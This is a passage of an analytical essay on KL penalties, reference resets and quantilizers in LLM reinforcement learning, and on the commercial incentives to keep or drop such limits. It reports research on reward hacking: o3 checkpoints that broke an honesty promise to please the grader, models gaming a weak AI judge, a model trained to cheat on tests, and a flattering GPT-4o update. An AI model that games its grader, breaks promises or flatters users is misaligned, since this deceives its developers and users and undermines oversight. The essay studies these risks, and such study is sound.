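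The DAPO system scored 50 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, while the team's plain baseline scored 30. The team's breakdown of this gain lists five other changes but not the removal of the penalty, so we can't tell from it how much the penalty had been lowering performance.

Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) goes further, claiming that removing the penalty releases the model's full potential without making training unstable. Mistral gave more practical reasons in *Magistral* (2025). Its engineers found that the model diverged substantially even with the penalty, and they didn't think the penalty justified the compute needed to keep a copy of the reference model. Mistral reports a gain of nearly 50% on AIME 2024 for the whole training pipeline. It also found that the model kept or improved its ability to follow instructions and call software tools, so dropping the penalty did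 no obvious harm there. By September, *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) listed removing the penalty among well-established techniques.

### Keeping the penalty and moving the reference

NVIDIA, by contrast, kept a KL penalty in *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The team kept the penalty because it made training more stable and stopped the model from settling too early on a narrow range of answers. They thought the case for removing it applied mainly to raw base models, whereas theirs could already reason coherently.

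However, the penalty was tiny, with β = 0.0001. In the idealized formula for such training, an output's probability grows in proportion to e^(reward/β). At this β, a one-in-a-million output needs a reward only about 0.0014 points higher than all the others to become as likely as the rest combined. Real training stops well short of that ideal, but a penalty of this size is too small to serve as a safety limit.

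As training went on, even this penalty came to dominate the training objective, and the model's updates shrank. When test results had got much worse or stopped improving, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and restarted the optimizer. After one sharp fall in programming scores, a reset restored progress. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains came from the whole recipe, which also included new data, longer outputs and changes to the reward.

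A reset lets the model move away from its starting point again, just as retraining on users' picks moves a quantilizer's base distribution. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show how far it can go. If each stage of training reaches its ideal solution, then after t stages the probability of output x is proportional to

D(x) × e^(t × r(x)/β),

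where D is the original model and r the reward. Suppose a ruinous plan has a one-in-a-million chance in the original model and earns one point more than every other plan, and β = 1. With a fixed reference, its chance stays below three in a million however long training lasts. With a reset after each stage, it reaches about 55% after 14 stages. Every stage has the same strong penalty, and a developer who checked only the distance from the latest reference would find nothing unusual.

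Huang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they want to reach the highest reward efficiently. They prove that a fixed reference can make a basic form of reinforcement learning extremely slow. For the model to come within a small distance ε of the best possible reward, the penalty must be roughly as small as ε, and a penalty that weak doesn't prevent the model from nearly losing its best answers early in training. Under their assumptions, a strong penalty avoids this and makes each stage easier to learn, while resetting the reference lets the small improvements from each stage add up, so the penalty no longer limits the final model.

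*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same equivalence, in which k stages act like a penalty k times weaker. In its experiments, resetting the reference and weakening the penalty reached similar scores from the reward model, but resetting gave significantly higher true reward. So resetting the reference may be better than weakening the penalty, though it still optimizes harder.

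### Practice in 2026

Developers and researchers haven't settled on whether to use a reference penalty. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) trained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and used no reference penalty in its main runs. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) kept one in its baseline because, without it, training collapsed when rewards were rare. But that penalty measured distance from the model's recent outputs, so it limited how fast the model could change but not how much it could change in total.

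The penalty's effect on performance depends on its strength and form. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a penalty of 0.04 delayed the collapse of a long training run, but accuracy was much lower. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared ways of calculating the penalty and found that larger values hurt performance. But when the training data came from slightly outdated copies of the model, two of these methods kept training stable, while training without a penalty was unstable.

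*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models on two domains because training on one can reduce performance on the other. In one comparison, a model trained without a KL penalty averaged 74% on one domain and 4% on the other. With the usual penalty, it averaged 61% and 34%. In another comparison, the usual penalty lowered the combined average from 53% to 30%.

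Forward KL, a reversed version of the penalty, beat having no penalty in all three comparisons. It penalizes the model for neglecting outputs that the reference often produces, which is the wrong thing to penalize for a quantilizer's purposes. For the earlier example of a model that raises a one-in-a-billion output to 1% and otherwise behaves like its reference, the usual penalty is 0.15 nats and forward KL is only about 0.01. Developers may thus have good commercial reasons to keep a penalty that does almost nothing to stop rare disasters from becoming common.

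Developers also have other ways to preserve a model's abilities. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixed some of the earlier training text into reinforcement learning. The model became better at predicting such text than it was at the start, and it avoided the large loss in mathematical performance that came with a KL penalty. Ferbach and colleagues showed that mixing in unselected data can also protect a base distribution from drift, but their guarantee requires most of the data to be unselected. The mixtures in the 2026 paper included some with only 0.2% or 0.5% earlier training text.

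### Why the penalty is a poor stand-in for a quantilizer

This history partly supports the prediction that developers drop limits that reduce performance. Most of the 2025 recipes trained models against answers that a program could check. Such a check is a better proxy than a model of human ratings, though it can still be wrong. A designer who followed Gillen's rule would also allow more optimization for a more reliable proxy. Removing the penalty in mathematics may therefore be sensible, and it is only weak evidence about whether the same company would remove a limit from a system that gives business advice.

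The penalty may also have provided little protection. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model to score well with a weak AI judge, then had a stronger judge assess the results. The model gamed the weak judge to a similar extent with no penalty and with each of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier result. A company's decision to drop this kind of safeguard therefore doesn't show that it would drop one that worked.

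A developer can build a rough quantilizer by sampling several outputs and ranking them, without changing how the model is trained. Getting the same behaviour from a single sample would require training the model to produce it. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem. Since nobody yet knows how to do this well, competition is very unlikely to explain the absence of trained quantilizers.

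One of the stated reasons does apply to quantilizers, though. NVIDIA's team found that a fixed reference penalizes useful change, and a quantilizer's base distribution is a fixed reference. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 built on that model can solve it at most once in 100. Reasoning training is valuable because it can make such rare successes common. The DAPO team's model went from answering almost no AIME problems correctly to answering about half. A company that accepted a tenfold limit on improvement at such tasks would fall far behind, unless its users or its own later training made up the difference.

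Public evidence also covers only part of the industry. The DAPO team complained that the leading companies conceal the key details of how they train reasoning models, so the published recipes can't show whether those companies still use a penalty.

### What more training did to o3

If developers respond to competition with more reinforcement learning, the models may change in ways that benchmarks don't reveal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, would reward.

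These two motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so the team set them against each other. They trained two copies of the same version, each on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set stated the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the job.

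With a version from early in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. Across 14 other coding tests, which used harmless preferences such as the style of quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader more often, on average, as training progressed, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. Its preference between users and developers changed comparatively little.

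In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of training but didn't compare runs with and without a soft limit, so the study doesn't show that a KL penalty or a quantilizer would have prevented the change. It does weaken the hope that the market will correct such problems, because a reward-seeking model can look as good as an aligned one whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A company that compares the two on ordinary tests then has no reason to prefer the aligned model.

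### Reasons a company might accept the cost

Some excess optimization makes a product plainly worse. The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook on RLHF lists symptoms including nonsensical text, repetition, switching between languages, and readable mathematics with badly wrong answers. Customers wouldn't pay for such a model, so developers limit optimization for their own benefit. NVIDIA's team kept its penalty for similar reasons.

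This self-interest extends only to faults that customers notice and dislike. Users at first liked the GPT-4o update that flattered them. In the trading example, a strategy that risks a crash may earn the firm more than a safe one until the crash happens, and much of the damage then falls on people who never bought the product.

The reader who doubted that organisations would supervise process did see one way for process-supervised systems to win. A company building a robot arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or combine a general vision network with a general action network. The combination is likely to be cheaper because many customers share the cost of training each part. A safer design can survive competition if it also has an advantage like this. Quantilizers have no obvious equivalent, except perhaps that a system that behaves much like a competent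 person is easier to insure or to explain to a regulator.

A narrower limit would also be less of a handicap. DeepMind expected a large handicap because the limit applies to everything the model does. A company might be more willing to quantilize if it only had to do so in dangerous areas, such as trading strategies or laboratory plans. It would then have to decide which areas are safe enough to exempt, and a mistake there would be the flaw Gillen warned about.

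A company that accepts a sacrifice may later stop accepting it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, which shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. A cap on optimization that depends on one developer's promise could be withdrawn in the same way. But a cap is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, so the decision doesn't prove that Anthropic or anyone else would abandon a cap.

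A rule that binds every competitor would remove the disadvantage. Suppose each of two vendors could gain customers by lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 while the other keeps it at 0.1. If both lower it, neither gains customers from the other, and the limit on risk is ten times as high for everyone. Both might prefer a law that keeps q at 0.1, even though neither would keep it there alone. The law would also need to fix the base distribution, or vendors could comply with the rule on q and change the distribution instead. Inspectors would need access to training records, because they can't determine q from a finished answer.

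### How reruns change the incentive

Outer loops make soft optimization easier to sell, because users who want better results can select further by themselves. This further selection also makes soft optimization less protective. The table shows both effects for two vendors whose systems draw on the same base distribution. Scores follow a bell curve, and users pick by the vendors' own score. The table gives the average score in standard deviations above ordinary work.

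| Vendor's setting | Score, first draft | Limit on risk | Score, best of ten | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times base | 2.52 | 100 times base |
| q = 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times base | 3.25 | 1,000 times base |

A customer of the softer vendor who compares ten drafts can close most of the quality gap with a rival's first draft. She may therefore have little reason to switch, which gives the vendor less reason to lower q. Redrawing can even be faster than training. In the example that Huang and colleagues use to show how slow reinforcement learning can be, a user who can recognise the best answer needs at most about six attempts on average to get it from the original model.

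But the rival's customers can compare drafts too. If everyone picks the best of ten, the gap between the vendors narrows only from about 0.9 to 0.7 standard deviations. To close it, the softer vendor's customer would have to choose from roughly a hundred drafts. At five minutes per draft, she would spend more than eight hours reading, while the rival's customer would spend less than one. A script could compare the drafts for the price of the computing.

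Commercial pressure to drop soft optimization therefore tends to be weak where soft optimization gives little protection. When scripts select among the outputs, a vendor loses few sales by keeping the limit, but the limit adds little safety because the scripts restore the lost optimization. The limit remains much more effective when people read the drafts, but customers then have a real reason to prefer a vendor without it.

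A soft default can still be worth having when only some customers choose among several drafts. Suppose 90% of customers use the first draft and 10% pick the best of ten. With q = 0.1, the limit on risk is 10 times the base risk for the first group and 100 times for the second, which averages 19 times per customer. If the vendor lowered q to 0.01 so that the second group no longer needed to choose, and everyone used the first draft, the limit would be 100 times for every customer. Whether the vendor lowers q depends on how much the second group pays.
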